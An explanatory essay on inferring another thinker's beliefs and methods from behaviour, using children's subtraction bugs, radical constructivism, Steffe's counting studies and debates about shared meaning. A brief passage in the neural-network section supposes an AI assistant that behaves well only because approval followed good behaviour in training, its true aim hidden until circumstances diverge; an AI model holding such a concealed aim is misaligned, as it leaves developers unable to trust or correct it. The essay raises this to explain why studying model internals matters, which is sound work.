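# Can a model of another mind, built from its behaviour, be verified?

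## What is inferred when we say what another thinker believes or means?

People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, goals and concepts. A driver slows down because she believes the bridge is icy. A dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out. A pupil who counts whales as fish has a different concept of fish from a biologist's. A concept here is whatever a thinker uses to group things together and draw inferences about them. In each case the evidence is behaviour, which is what a person, animal or machine does or says in response to what it encounters. The belief, goal or concept is a hypothesis to explain that behaviour.

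If something thinks, or behaves as though it does, how much can we tell from its behaviour about what it thinks? This question is narrower than the old philosophical problem of other minds, which is whether other people have minds at all. It is hard to answer because different inner workings can produce the same behaviour. School arithmetic is a good example because the rival workings can be written down exactly.

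### One answer, several methods

A child works out 58 − 32 and correctly writes 26. The obvious inference is that she can subtract, but she would also get 26 if she took the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever was on top, since 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 3 is 2.

For 52 − 37, correct subtraction gives 15, while the smaller-from-larger rule gives 25, because the child takes 2 from 7 and 3 from 5. If she writes 25, she is probably not using the correct method, though she may only have made a careless mistake.

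We can't tell from the answer 25 which wrong rule she follows. A child who borrows a ten to turn the 2 into 12, but forgets to reduce the 5, also gets 25. The two wrong rules give the same answer whenever the lower digit exceeds the upper by exactly five, as 7 exceeds 2, but they give different answers to 52 − 38.

| Problem | Borrowing | Counting up | Smaller from larger | Borrowing without reducing the next digit |
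|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 32 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 14 | 26 | 24 |

Teachers can misidentify the method behind a student's wrong answer. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, give the example of Max, who subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253. His instructor tells him that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 when he borrowed. But Max has never borrowed; he takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. He doesn't understand the advice and decides that he must be stupid. When the advice has no effect, the instructor also concludes that Max is stupid.

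An algebra pupil who writes −4 for (−2)² may be reading it as −(2²), or may be multiplying −2 by the exponent. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, point out that (−3)² separates these rules, because the first gives −9 and the second gives −6, while the correct answer is 9. The follow-up (−2)³ would work less well, because the first rule gives −8, which is also the right answer. They also prove that a tutor who has only the problem and the pupil's answer learns nothing more about the pupil by reasoning for longer, so any new information has to come from the pupil.

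The table's column for counting up, however, is based on a real method. A child who counts up solves 52 − 37 by going from 37 to 40, then to 50, then to 52, and adding the steps (3 + 10 + 2 = 15). *Interleaved Learning in Elementary School Mathematics* lists this method as "indirect addition" alongside the standard written procedure. People report using it on problems such as 52 − 49, according to *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*.

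Borrowing and counting up are two methods of subtraction that give the same answer to every problem. To find 52 − 37, a student can borrow by rewriting 52 as forty and twelve, which leaves the total unchanged, or count up to find the number that must be added to 37 to make 52. Since only one number is correct and both methods give it, we can't determine which method a student used from answers alone, however long the test is.

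### BUGGY and the diagnosis of wrong rules

In the 1970s the computer scientists John Seely Brown and Richard Burton turned this kind of diagnosis into a research programme. They borrowed the programmer's word "bug" for a small, definite fault in a procedure. Their system, BUGGY, appears in the 1977 report and in their better-known 1978 paper. It was based on the idea that many pupils whose errors seem random are faithfully following a wrong procedure.

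Whenever a column in an addition came to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. He had spent much of a school year with a teacher who thought his arithmetic was erratic. Given a word problem that called for 2975 + 1828, he set up the sum correctly but answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

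To find such rules, Brown and colleagues broke a skill into steps, such as finding a column difference or borrowing from the next column. They stored an average of two or three faulty versions alongside each correct step. The computer could then swap in the faulty versions, singly or in combination, run the altered procedure on the problems a pupil had done, and pick out the alterations that reproduced the pupil's answers.

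BUGGY was also a training game, in which the computer played a pupil with a bug and teachers set it problems. One team saw that the pupil had answered 13 to 17 + 5. After trying similar sums, such as 18 + 6, they theorised that when a column comes to more than nine, the pupil adds the carry to the units digit and writes down the result. This fitted every answer they had seen. But for 21 + 39, where their rule gives 51, the pupil answered 15, because it was adding up all the digits. The team had tested their theory only on problems much like the one that suggested it. Brown and colleagues recommend instead holding at least two hypotheses at once and choosing problems on which they disagree.

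The standard of evidence in this work was high. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) took the claim that a child "has" a bug to predict both which problems the child will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They required one bug to account for an entire test. Right answers are evidence too. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI tutors, includes a pupil who answers eight subtraction problems and gets right only the two that need no borrowing. The smaller-from-larger rule predicts all eight answers, while carelessness does not explain why the errors fall exactly where borrowing is needed.

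In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) reports that analysis of thousands of pupils' work found 76 different subtraction bugs. If a pupil makes no slips, their answers match the faulty procedure digit for digit. Yet VanLehn insists that a bug is a notation for a pattern of errors and does not explain it. Bugs can also come and go within a single test. In one test he reproduces, the pupil sometimes borrows correctly, sometimes leaves the next digit unreduced, and sometimes takes the ten from the leftmost column instead of the adjacent one.

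He attributes these errors to a steadier underlying cause. The pupils' textbooks introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the adjacent column is also the leftmost. A pupil who has learned to borrow from the column that is both adjacent and leftmost gets stuck on a three-column problem and improvises, not always in the same way. On this account, the pupil also faced an inference problem, because the worked examples fitted two procedures and didn't show which one the teacher meant.

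### Three claims about what behaviour leaves open

Discussions of other minds often run together three claims, and the subtraction example can keep them apart.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour *observed so far* does not settle what is happening in the thinker's mind. The answer 26 to 58 − 32 does not show whether the child subtracts correctly or takes the smaller digit from the larger. Almost everyone accepts this, and the practical remedy is to set a better-chosen problem. But after any finite number of problems, some rival rule will agree with every answer so far and differ on a problem nobody has set. Most such rivals are far-fetched, but ruling them out takes some assumption about what children are like, which the answers alone do not provide.

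It is much bolder to claim that even *all possible* behaviour would not settle what is going on inside a thinker. If behaviour means only answers to subtraction problems, borrowing and counting up cannot be told apart. The same is true of two wrong rules for addition that Brown and colleagues describe. One pupil adds each column without carrying and writes the number of carries at the front. Another carries, but puts the carried digit to the left of the next digit in the top number, so that an 8 becomes an 18. Both write 243 for 89 + 64. They agree on every other sum too, because the misplaced carry grows by one at each column whose own digits add up to ten or more, so it ends up equal to the number of those columns.

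Real children provide more evidence than their answers. They cross out digits, take longer over some problems than others, and can reply when asked how they did it. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tested how much seeing written working helps with diagnosis. It showed nine language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) one mistake made under a faulty rule and asked for the answer the same rule would give to a differently worded problem. The models were right 40% of the time, compared with 66% when asked to solve problems correctly. Seeing the steps as well as the answer raised their accuracy by 3 to 15 percentage points. So the bold claim holds in full only if two thinkers are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs, including explanations and anything else that counts as output, for every possible input. Even then, one might subtract by borrowing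 and the other by counting up, and someone who could look inside might see the difference.

A philosopher may go further still and make the strongest claim, which is that all the facts, including those about the thinker's internals, leave some attributions of meaning or belief open. When a child borrows in subtraction, she writes a small 1 beside a 2 to make 12. She may mean ten ones by it, or it may be just a mark that the routine requires. The second reading is a real possibility, since VanLehn reports that most pupils treat arithmetic procedures as arbitrary shuffling of symbols. Asking her more questions, or looking at how she does the sum, might well settle the matter. The philosopher's claim would apply to her only if both readings still fit a complete record of her brain, her schooling and everything she would ever say.

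That would matter only if the two readings conflicted. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and both statements are true. Similarly, a procedure can be divided into steps in more than one way. Alternative descriptions of this sort differ only in notation, so having more than one leaves nothing about the child unsettled.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Not knowing which account is right is different from there being no right account. The first is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence is compatible with two or more conflicting accounts, at most one of which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, or bullying or neglect may cause both, and we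 can't tell which from the correlation alone. An earlier version of the entry, *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, uses "contrastive underdetermination" for cases where the same evidence confirms rival theories equally well, or nearly so.

Indeterminacy means that several conflicting accounts fit all the facts, and no further fact makes one of them right. We can distinguish it from underdetermination by imagining an observer who knows everything. If the child's answers merely underdetermine her method, this observer knows whether she borrowed or counted up. But if what she means by the small 1 is indeterminate, even this observer has no grounds for preferring one reading.

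Moving from underdetermination to indeterminacy always takes an extra premise. If all possible behaviour fits two accounts, behaviour underdetermines the choice between them. To conclude that neither account is the right one, we must add that behaviour is all there is to having a belief or a concept. Anyone who thinks the child's inner steps are facts about her will deny that. An extra premise is also needed if a complete physical record fits both accounts. Indeterminacy then follows only if the record leaves out no relevant fact, and anyone who takes meaning to be something beyond the physical facts will say that it does leave one out.

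Ernst von Glasersfeld, a philosopher of knowledge and learning, held that a model of another mind can fit what has been observed but can never be shown to match the other's own concepts. This is a claim about what an observer can establish. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a different kind of claim. He argued that conflicting translations of a language could each fit all the facts, so no fact would make one of them correct.

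### Neural networks, weights and activations

Many AI systems provide a new kind of test case for this old question because we can examine their internal workings, which we mostly cannot do with children.

An artificial neural network is a system of many small calculations arranged in layers. Each unit, or "neuron", takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the outcome on. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and its function turns negative totals into zero. Given the inputs 3 and 1, it computes 6 − 1 and passes on 5. Given 1 and 4, it computes 2 − 4 and passes on 0. The weights, which the network has learned, are the same in both cases. The 5 and the 0 are activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a particular input.

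The weights start out random, and an automatic procedure adjusts them a little after each training example to make the network's output slightly better. A language model is a neural network trained this way on text. It learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). After "To be or not to", it should put most of the probability on "be". It writes a passage one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, so that it becomes an assistant that follows instructions instead of just continuing text.

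No one writes down the rules that such a model ends up using, so researchers are in much the same position as the teacher with the child's homework. For example, a model choosing between "is" and "are" might make the verb agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. Both rules give "are" after "the keys", but after "the keys to the cabinet" the first gives "are" and the second gives "is". Linguists test models on sentences like this for the same reason that a teacher sets 52 − 37. Millière and Buckner distinguish more generally between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is the underlying ability. A model can answer correctly without that ability, for instance because the test questions, or very similar ones, were in its training text.

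Researchers therefore want to know what produces a model's answers, as well as whether the answers are good. What a model will do in an untested situation depends on the concepts and rules behind its answers, and two models with identical test results may behave differently there. It also depends on the model's aims. One assistant might behave well because it gives weight to people's interests, and another because approval followed good behaviour in training. The two could be indistinguishable until their aims require different actions. To decide how far to trust an assistant, a developer needs to know which aim it has.

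In principle, a researcher can read every weight in a trained model and record every activation as it responds to a prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron. But the largest models have billions or even trillions of weights, and none is labelled with its function. These numbers determine what the model will do next, but a person can look at all of them without learning which concepts, if any, the model is using.

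## Why can a model of another mind fit without being shown to match?

Von Glasersfeld's claim about other minds applies a general theory of knowledge that he named radical constructivism. According to this theory, people build their own knowledge and can judge it only by how well it works in their experience. They can't check whether it corresponds to a world beyond experience.

The theory starts from an old sceptical argument. An apple looks yellow and tastes sweet. To check whether our senses show us the apple as it really is, we would have to compare what we perceive with the unperceived apple, but we can only look at it or taste it again. In *Knowledge as Environmental Fit*, von Glasersfeld and Cobb (1983) compare us to someone who wants to know how much a telescope magnifies but has no other way to see or measure what it shows.

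They think that the sceptics' argument can't be answered. But instead of concluding that nobody knows anything, they change what they ask of knowledge.

### Matching paint and fitting keys

Von Glasersfeld explained the change in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* (1984) with two everyday words, "match" and "fit". Someone repairing a wall looks for paint that matches the colour already there. In traditional theories, knowledge must match the world in a similar way, but in structure instead of colour. The parts of a matching model are related to one another as the parts of the real thing are.

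A key fits a lock if it opens the lock. Differently shaped keys can open the same lock, and a burglar may open it with a paper clip or a credit card. Von Glasersfeld thought that we are all in the burglar's position. When an idea works, we learn only that it works, not how the world is made or how many other ideas would have worked too.

The decorator can also hold the sample against the wall and see both at once, whereas the burglar finds out only whether the door opens.

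Von Glasersfeld found the same relation in evolution. Natural selection only removes what fails. It doesn't mould the surviving species to fit their environment, though the word "adapted" may suggest that it does. Sharks and jellyfish survive in the same sea with very different bodies, and many other bodies would have worked as well. He held that experience likewise eliminates ideas that don't work. An idea is viable as long as it keeps working in new experience.

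Von Glasersfeld and Cobb point out that the comparison has limits. An organism can't change its genes if they don't work, whereas a thinker can drop an idea that doesn't work and try another. Whether an idea works also depends on the thinker's goals, which needn't have anything to do with survival.

### The argument about other minds

A teacher's model of a pupil is also an idea that has to work. According to von Glasersfeld and Steffe (1991), in *Conceptual Models in Educational Research and Practice*, working with children is like working with foreigners when you share only fragments of a language. Children who are trying to solve a problem rarely act at random. To find a child's method, an investigator has to imagine a reasonable path from what the child visibly does to the answer. Their argument about the result can be set out in four steps:

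1. The observer builds the model out of the observer's own concepts.
2. The other person's thinking is never directly accessible to the observer.
3. So the observer can't compare the model with that thinking to see whether they match.
4. So the most the observer can have is a model that fits the observations so far and remains viable as new ones come in.

The first premise is a useful warning, since Max's instructor saw a borrowing mistake in the work of a boy who had never borrowed, but it doesn't rule out a match. A map is made of ink and paper, yet its streets can have the same arrangement as the city's. In the same way, a model built from a teacher's concepts could have the same structure as a child's method.

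The argument depends mainly on the second premise, since the third step follows directly from it. Von Glasersfeld and Steffe argue that asking the child would not refute this premise, because the listener has to interpret the child's words and can only do so with the listener's own concepts.

The move from the third step to the fourth assumes that only a direct comparison could show that a model matches. Von Glasersfeld and Steffe don't argue for this separately, and the main objections to their conclusion depend on whether this assumption is true.

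Von Glasersfeld had already worked with a chimpanzee called Lana, whose thinking was harder to infer than a child's. In the early 1970s he designed Yerkish, an artificial language of geometric symbols, for her to use at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta. Lana pressed symbols on a keyboard connected to a computer, which checked the grammar of each string and recorded it. If she pressed the keys for "please machine give piece of apple", the machine gave her some apple. The record showed exactly which keys she pressed and in what order, but not whether "please" was a request to her or only the key that had to come first.

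### Steffe's studies of children's counting

Leslie Steffe, a mathematics educator at the University of Georgia, turned this view of other minds into a research method called the teaching experiment. Cobb and Steffe (1983), in *The Constructivist Researcher as Teacher and Model Builder*, describe it as a series of teaching sessions and individual interviews lasting from six weeks to two years. The researchers usually do the teaching themselves, because they think that what children learn depends heavily on how they and their teachers interact. The main purpose is to improve the researchers' model of the child.

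Steffe called an observer's model of another person's knowledge a second-order model. Sánchez Gómez (2014), in *Methodological Issues of Second-Order Model Building*, defines it as a reconstruction of a student's thought from the student's observed behaviour and an analysis of the concepts involved. A child's own knowledge of numbers, which the child uses to deal with the world, is a first-order model.

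Steffe gave the two levels confusingly similar names. "Students' mathematics" is whatever mathematical knowledge the children have, and "the mathematics of students" is what researchers say about it. If a researcher writes that a girl is counting imagined cubes, that sentence belongs to the mathematics of students, and the girl may be doing something else. Cobb and Steffe warn that their models "must be distinguished from what might go on in children's heads".

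Steffe and his colleagues sorted young children by what they need in order to count. Some can count only things they can see or touch. Others can count images of absent things, their own movements, or the number words as they say them. The most advanced count abstract units and need none of these supports.

Olive's *Children's Number Sequences* illustrates one of the steps between these types. A child counts six cubes, pointing at each. Someone covers the cubes and asks how many are under the cover. The child counts again, pointing at places on the cover. Olive interprets this to mean that the child has kept mental records of the earlier counting and is using them to project images of the cubes.

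Suppose the researcher in this example first thought the child could count only visible things. The counting over the cover doesn't fit that, so the researcher revises the model and supposes that the child is counting images. But the child might just be repeating a routine of pointing six times and saying six words, without imagining any cubes.

The researcher could then put four new cubes under one cloth and three under another, tell the child how many are under each, and ask how many there are altogether. The child has never counted these seven cubes, so she can't be repeating an earlier count. If she taps four times on one cloth and three times on the other while counting to seven, the idea that she is counting images still fits, although she might be counting the taps. If she puts up seven fingers without looking at the cloths, the better guess is that she is counting taps or other movements.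 If some weeks later she says "four" and goes straight on to "five, six, seven", the researcher needs a new model, because she no longer has to count the first four.

That last revision may have been needed because the earlier model was wrong or because the child had changed. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, on whom von Glasersfeld and Steffe rely, called a change in a person's concepts an accommodation. They think this often happens when someone recognises a familiar situation, does the usual thing and doesn't get the expected result. So a researcher may deliberately set a task on which the child's usual method will fail. Von Glasersfeld and Steffe admit that the researcher can't tell whether the child then made the accommodation or only seemed to. The researcher can confirm such a guess only by working with the child further, and has to decide on the spot how to do so.

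Critics have seen this flexibility as a lack of rigour. Von Glasersfeld and Steffe answer that a fixed series of tasks couldn't follow a child whose understanding is growing. That is reasonable, but a researcher who bases each new task on a favourite theory may never set the one that would refute it, like the teachers who played BUGGY.

It is also unclear how far a model of one child applies to another. Sánchez Gómez argues that nothing in radical constructivism supports applying the model more widely, since the theory treats each person's knowledge as that person's own construction. Researchers in Steffe's tradition reply that they have found substantial similarities between their models of different students. Sánchez Gómez would want a survey showing that similar researchers, working separately with similar students, arrive at equivalent models, and knew of no such survey in 2014. Until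 there is one, researchers should check each model on each new child. Von Glasersfeld and Steffe could accept that advice, because they judge a general model by whether it holds up with new children.

### Could we verify a theory of anything?

If we can verify a model only by comparing it directly with the thing it models, then we can't verify the theory of atoms either. That looks like a good reason to reject the argument, since it would rule out far more than knowledge of other minds.

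Von Glasersfeld accepted this consequence. He and Steffe say the same uncertainty affects even the "hardest" sciences. In *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, von Glasersfeld (2001) quotes a comparison by Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, in which a man tries to understand a watch he can't open. He sees the hands move and hears the ticking. He may imagine a mechanism that explains everything he observes, but he can't be sure it is the only one that would, and he can never compare it with the real mechanism.

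This reply is consistent, but it makes the conclusion about minds much less alarming. If a model of a child's method is unverifiable only in the way that atomic theory is, teachers can still hope for a model as well supported as atomic theory, and most would be happy with that.

The watch example also shows that "not accessible" can mean two things. We may simply lack the right tool, in which case a jeweller could open the watch. Or the watch may be inaccessible in the sceptic's sense, because even after the jeweller opens it we only have more experiences to interpret. If a mind is inaccessible only for lack of a tool, the second premise may stop being true, and it may already be false of neural networks, whose activations researchers can read. No tool could make a mind accessible in the sceptic's sense, but in that sense ordinary objects such as chairs are just as inaccessible.

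Von Glasersfeld's claim that a match can *never* be shown depends on the sceptical sense. But his argument sounds most plausible in the ordinary sense, in which a child's thoughts are hidden while her pencil is visible.

### Does the theory undermine itself?

Radical constructivists say that nobody can know how things really are, yet they seem to be telling us how knowledge really works. In *Knowing without Metaphysics*, von Glasersfeld (1991) says that he would contradict his own principles if he claimed that constructivism was a true description of an objective state of affairs, so he offers it as a way of thinking, to be judged by its usefulness. When people accuse him of denying that the book on the table exists, he replies that he has never said there is no real world, only that we can't know it.

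This avoids the contradiction, but it weakens his case against anyone who disagrees. Suppose a psychologist finds it useful to say that her model matches what a child is really doing. If usefulness is the test, she needs a practical reason to stop. Von Glasersfeld does offer practical benefits. He thinks teachers do better if they treat whatever a pupil produces as something that makes sense to the pupil. But Brown and Burton treated pupils' errors the same way when they looked for bugs, without having to give up the idea that a pupil really follows one procedure rather than another.

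He also tends to state the negative half of his theory as plain fact. He calls the sceptics' argument irrefutable, and he and Steffe write that no one can ever discover hard facts about another person's thoughts. By his own standard, these claims should also count as models that have worked so far.

### Why do some models keep working?

Suppose a teacher decides, after seeing a boy's answers to five subtraction problems, that he always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. She then correctly predicts every digit of his next twenty answers, many of which are wrong. It would be a remarkable coincidence if her model had nothing in common with what he was doing.

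Von Glasersfeld called it an illusion to think a theory that keeps working must reflect the structure of an independent reality. His account of evolution suggests another explanation for the success, which is that people throw away models that fail, so the ones they still have are those that have worked.

That would explain why the teacher's model fits the first five answers, since she would have dropped it otherwise, but not why it fits the next twenty, which she predicted before she saw them. Von Glasersfeld and Cobb rely here on the philosopher David Hume, who argued that there is no logical reason why the future should resemble the past. They say we assume it does for practical reasons, since we couldn't otherwise learn from experience. But if practical need justifies this assumption, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also justify supposing that the model's steady success has a cause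 in the boy.

The comparison with evolution can also be used against von Glasersfeld. Selection only removes what fails, but what fails depends on the environment. Sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies because water resists anything that moves fast through it. Someone who had never seen the sea could learn something about it from their shape, even though jellyfish survive there without being streamlined. Failures are informative too, and von Glasersfeld himself allows that we meet reality's constraints. The burglar learns something about the lock from every key that doesn't turn, and if there were only ten possible keys, nine failures would identify the right one.

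He would answer that the number of possible keys is unlimited. The teacher's twenty successes show that the boy follows her rule or some other rule that gives the same answers, and she can't list all the others. This defence is better than the appeal to selection, but it depends on there being rival models that work equally well, and the four-step argument includes no premise about rivals.

### Comparing a model and confirming it

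Von Glasersfeld's own examples suggest that evidence can build up without a direct comparison. He and Cobb describe someone who glances out of the window and sees a dark patch on the lawn. If the patch is gone when the person looks again, it was probably a trick of the eyes. If it is still there, feels wet, and someone else sees it too, the person becomes quite sure that it exists.

Von Glasersfeld gives a similar example about another mind. You are meeting a friend, and it has snowed overnight. You know that the longer road is quicker in snow, so you predict that your friend will take it. If he does, and says the snow was why, you will be much more confident about how he was thinking. Von Glasersfeld calls this corroboration and says it gives us the only objectivity we can have. He and Cobb say that a concept gains "second-order viability" when it works both for dealing with the world ourselves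 and for explaining how other people deal with it.

Most people would say that the friend's choice of road *confirms* the guess about his reasoning. In this sense, evidence confirms a hypothesis by making it more probable, which it does if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. We don't have to see what the hypothesis describes.

The teacher of the girl who wrote 25 for 52 − 37 thinks that she is either taking the smaller digit from the larger or borrowing without reducing the next digit, and considers these equally likely. The teacher sets 52 − 38, for which the first rule gives 26 and the second gives 24. The girl writes 26. If a child following the first rule would give that answer 95% of the time, and a child following the second would give it by mistake 1% of the time, the odds in favour of the first rule rise from even to 95 to 1, a probability of about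 99%. The teacher reaches this figure without observing the girl's thinking.

So it may still be possible to confirm a model that can't be compared directly with the mind it describes, though the teacher can't be certain of it if only a direct comparison could make her certain. Von Glasersfeld comes close to admitting this in a parenthesis of 1984. He says that further experience shows our theories to be either reliable or not, unless we bring in probability and so give up the condition that knowledge must be certain, but most scientists gave up that condition long ago.

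A constructivist can still object to the calculation because the teacher chose both hypotheses, described them in her own terms, and based her percentages on her own experience of children. She may have learned only that the first rule will keep predicting the girl's answers better than the second. But if the girl follows the first rule, we can also predict how she gets her answers. For example, she won't borrow, so she shouldn't cross out the 5 when she works on paper. The more varied the predictions that come true, the harder it is to believe that the rule only happens to match her answers.

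The calculation doesn't help, however, when two hypotheses predict the same thing, as the two wrong rules for addition in the previous section do. Whatever sum the teacher sets, the answer is equally likely under both rules. If she starts out thinking the rules are equally likely, she will still think so after a thousand sums.

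## Does conversation confirm that two people mean the same thing?

When a pupil's answers fit two methods, her teacher can ask which one she used. Most of what we know about other people's thoughts comes from what they say, and we normally assume we have understood them. Von Glasersfeld thought we are too confident about this because we misunderstand what happens when people talk.

### The conduit metaphor

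English speakers talk about "putting ideas into words", "getting a point across" and "getting something out of" an article. In a 1979 essay, the linguist Michael Reddy called this way of speaking the conduit metaphor. In this metaphor, the speaker packs a thought into words, the words carry it to the listener, and the listener unpacks it. Reddy counted about 140 English expressions that use the metaphor and only 30 to 40 that avoid it.

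He suggested a different picture, in which people live on walled-off plots of land and can exchange only drawings. Alex, whose plot is wooded, makes a wooden rake and sends Bob a drawing of it. Bob's plot is full of rocks, so he starts making the head out of stone. It turns out very heavy, so he decides the tool must be for digging up rocks and gives it two large prongs. After a long exchange of drawings they may end up with the same tool, but each man can only guess what the other has made.

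Von Glasersfeld came to a similar view by thinking about telegraphs. In *The Constructivist View of Communication*, he repeats an example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A florist in Vienna can "send" roses to America by cabling a number, which an American florist looks up in a copy of the same list. The cable transmits just the number, so the American florist can choose the right item only because they already have the list.

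Von Glasersfeld argues in *Why I Consider Myself a Cybernetician* that children have to build up the meanings of words for themselves, because we can't explain new words to them in words until they already know quite a few. Other people then correct them. In *On the Concept of Interpretation* (1983), he describes children who slam the door when told to shut it, get scolded, and learn what the adults wanted. He also imagines someone who hears that a mermaid has a woman's head and torso and a fish's tail, but not that the tail replaces the legs. This person may imagine a creature with both legs and a tail, and will go on doing so until a picture or a remark conflicts with the idea.

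People stop making these adjustments when they no longer run into trouble. According to *Knowing without Metaphysics*, finding a fit "simply means not to notice any discrepancies". Von Glasersfeld noticed a discrepancy when he moved to the United States in 1966. A young man who had helped with the furniture said "See you later" as he left. In the English von Glasersfeld knew from Dublin and southern England, this meant later the same day, and it took him some time to learn that Americans didn't necessarily mean the same day.

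### Two meanings of "aunt"

Ann thinks "aunt" means only a parent's sister. Ben, like most English speakers, also counts an uncle's wife. Ann's uncles never married, so nobody in her family has had a reason to correct her.

Ben tells Ann that his aunt Carol is ill. Carol is married to his father's brother, but Ann takes her to be a sister of his mother or father. Ann says she is sorry and asks after Carol the following week. Neither of them has any reason to think that Ann has misunderstood, so the misunderstanding could last for decades.

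These smooth conversations give Ann evidence that Ben means what she means, but only to the extent that they would probably have revealed a difference. Suppose Ann starts by thinking it equally likely that Ben uses the word as she does or differently. Suppose also that, if he uses it differently, each conversation about their families has a 5% chance of revealing this. After twenty conversations that reveal no difference, the probability that he uses the word as she does has risen from 50% to about 74%, even though he actually uses it differently.

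If she asked whether his uncle's wife is his aunt, she would learn more from his reply than from all twenty conversations. But people seldom test each other's vocabulary this way, because they talk to find out things like how Carol is.

### What follows if words carry no meanings?

Von Glasersfeld's view of language can suggest three different claims: that signals do not contain meanings, that two speakers' concepts are never identical, and that no one can know whether they are.

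Signals clearly don't contain meanings. Someone who knows no English can't tell what "aunt" means from its sound. But this doesn't show that speakers' concepts differ. The two florists can have identical lists even though they send each other no flowers, and Alex and Bob can end up with the same rake.

To show that concepts are never identical, we would also need a premise about where concepts come from. Von Glasersfeld says that people abstract them from their own experience, and no two people have the same experiences. If Ann's concept of an aunt includes every memory she associates with aunts, then nobody else has it. But if it is whatever she uses to group people and draw inferences about them, different experiences can lead to the same concept. One child may learn to count with beads and another with apples, and both may acquire the concept of seven. Von Glasersfeld himself usually makes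 a more careful claim than "never". He says that compatible meanings needn't be the same, and that his readers' experiences are unlikely to have been identical to his.

The absence of meanings in signals doesn't imply that no one can know whether two concepts are identical either, since one florist could visit the other and compare lists. To support that claim, von Glasersfeld still needs the assumptions of his argument about other minds. No one can consistently claim to know both that concepts are never identical and that no one can know whether they are, because anyone who knew the first would know that Ann's concept differs from Ben's.

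Von Glasersfeld also concedes, in *The Constructivist View of Communication*, that communication is possible only because speakers of one language have had fairly similar experiences. Since he holds that nobody has access to another person's experience, he must be inferring this from the fact that conversations usually go well. The inference is reasonable, but it causes trouble for him, because someone who concludes from years of successful conversation that two friends probably mean much the same by "aunt" is reasoning in the same way.

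### Lerman's objection

Pupils in a mathematics class often seem to reach a shared understanding of, say, what a fraction is. Education researchers call this intersubjectivity. Radical constructivists hold that each pupil constructs her own reality, which makes it hard to see how two pupils could agree. Lerman (1996), in *Intersubjectivity in Mathematics Learning*, argued that radical constructivists can't explain intersubjectivity, and that extending their theory to include it would make the theory incoherent.

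This came from a disagreement about where meanings start. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose work Lerman drew on, described a baby reaching for something too far away. The mother sees what the baby wants and fetches it, and the reaching becomes pointing. Vygotsky thought that other people give the gesture its meaning first, and the child then adopts that meaning from them. Von Glasersfeld and Piaget would have said that the child discovers what she can make others do by holding out her hand, and that it would make little difference to her if a dog fetched the object instead.

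In *Interaction or Intersubjectivity?*, Steffe and Thompson (2000) replied that interaction and intersubjectivity both make sense within radical constructivism. Thompson later concluded, in *Constructivism in Mathematics Education*, that the two sides had used "intersubjectivity" differently. Lerman meant that people have the same or similar meanings, whereas Steffe and Thompson meant that people interpret each other in ways that don't conflict, even if their meanings differ without their knowing it. Ann and Ben have intersubjectivity in the second sense but, at least about uncles' wives, not in Lerman's. Thompson adds that he and Lerman also had it in the second sense, since each wrongly thought he understood the other.

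This is a good example of two people using a word differently, but it also shows that they can discover the difference. Although Thompson was one of the parties, he confidently states what Lerman meant, based on what Lerman wrote. A constructivist would call his diagnosis a viable model. It is also a model of someone else's concept that explains why an argument went wrong.

Part of the dispute was about more than a word. Lerman (2000), in *A Case of Interpretations of Social*, still maintained that radical constructivists have a weak image of the role of social life. Ben came to use "aunt" without causing trouble with his parents by learning how they and millions of others already used it. A theory that mentions only the absence of conflict between individuals leaves out much of why their uses agree.

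Matusov, in *Intersubjectivity Without Agreement*, uses "intersubjectivity" in yet another way, for how people coordinate their contributions to a joint activity. People who openly disagree can have intersubjectivity in this sense, because arguing is a joint activity.

### Shared meaning without identical concepts

Everyone in the Lerman dispute could agree that what is in Ann's head may differ from what is in Ben's. They could still disagree about whether two people must have the same thing in their heads to share a meaning. Several philosophers and psychologists have thought that they need not.

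The philosopher David Lewis compared language to driving on one side of the road. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, although keeping right would work just as well if everyone did it. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis analysed conventions as regularities that people follow because they expect others to follow them and want to do the same. English speakers could have used a different word for aunts, but each has a reason to use the word the others use. They need matching habits and expectations, but the mental processes behind these may vary from one speaker to the next.

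On this account, we can say that Ann is mistaken, because the convention among English speakers covers uncles' wives and she has learned only part of it. If we consider only two private meanings that haven't yet conflicted, it is harder to say why hers, rather than the other, needs correcting. Lewis's account still leaves a difficulty, because people's past use of a word fits more than one rule for its future use. The philosopher Saul Kripke later made this problem famous.

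According to the psychologist Herbert Clark, people in conversation understand each other by relying on common ground, which is what they both know or assume and take each other to know or assume. They add to it through a process Clark called grounding, in which the speaker looks for signs that the listener has understood, such as a nod or a sensible reply, and corrects the misunderstanding if the response suggests one. Nathan, Eilam and Kim (2006) describe Clark as treating all communication as a way to ground meaning, both in people's minds and socially.

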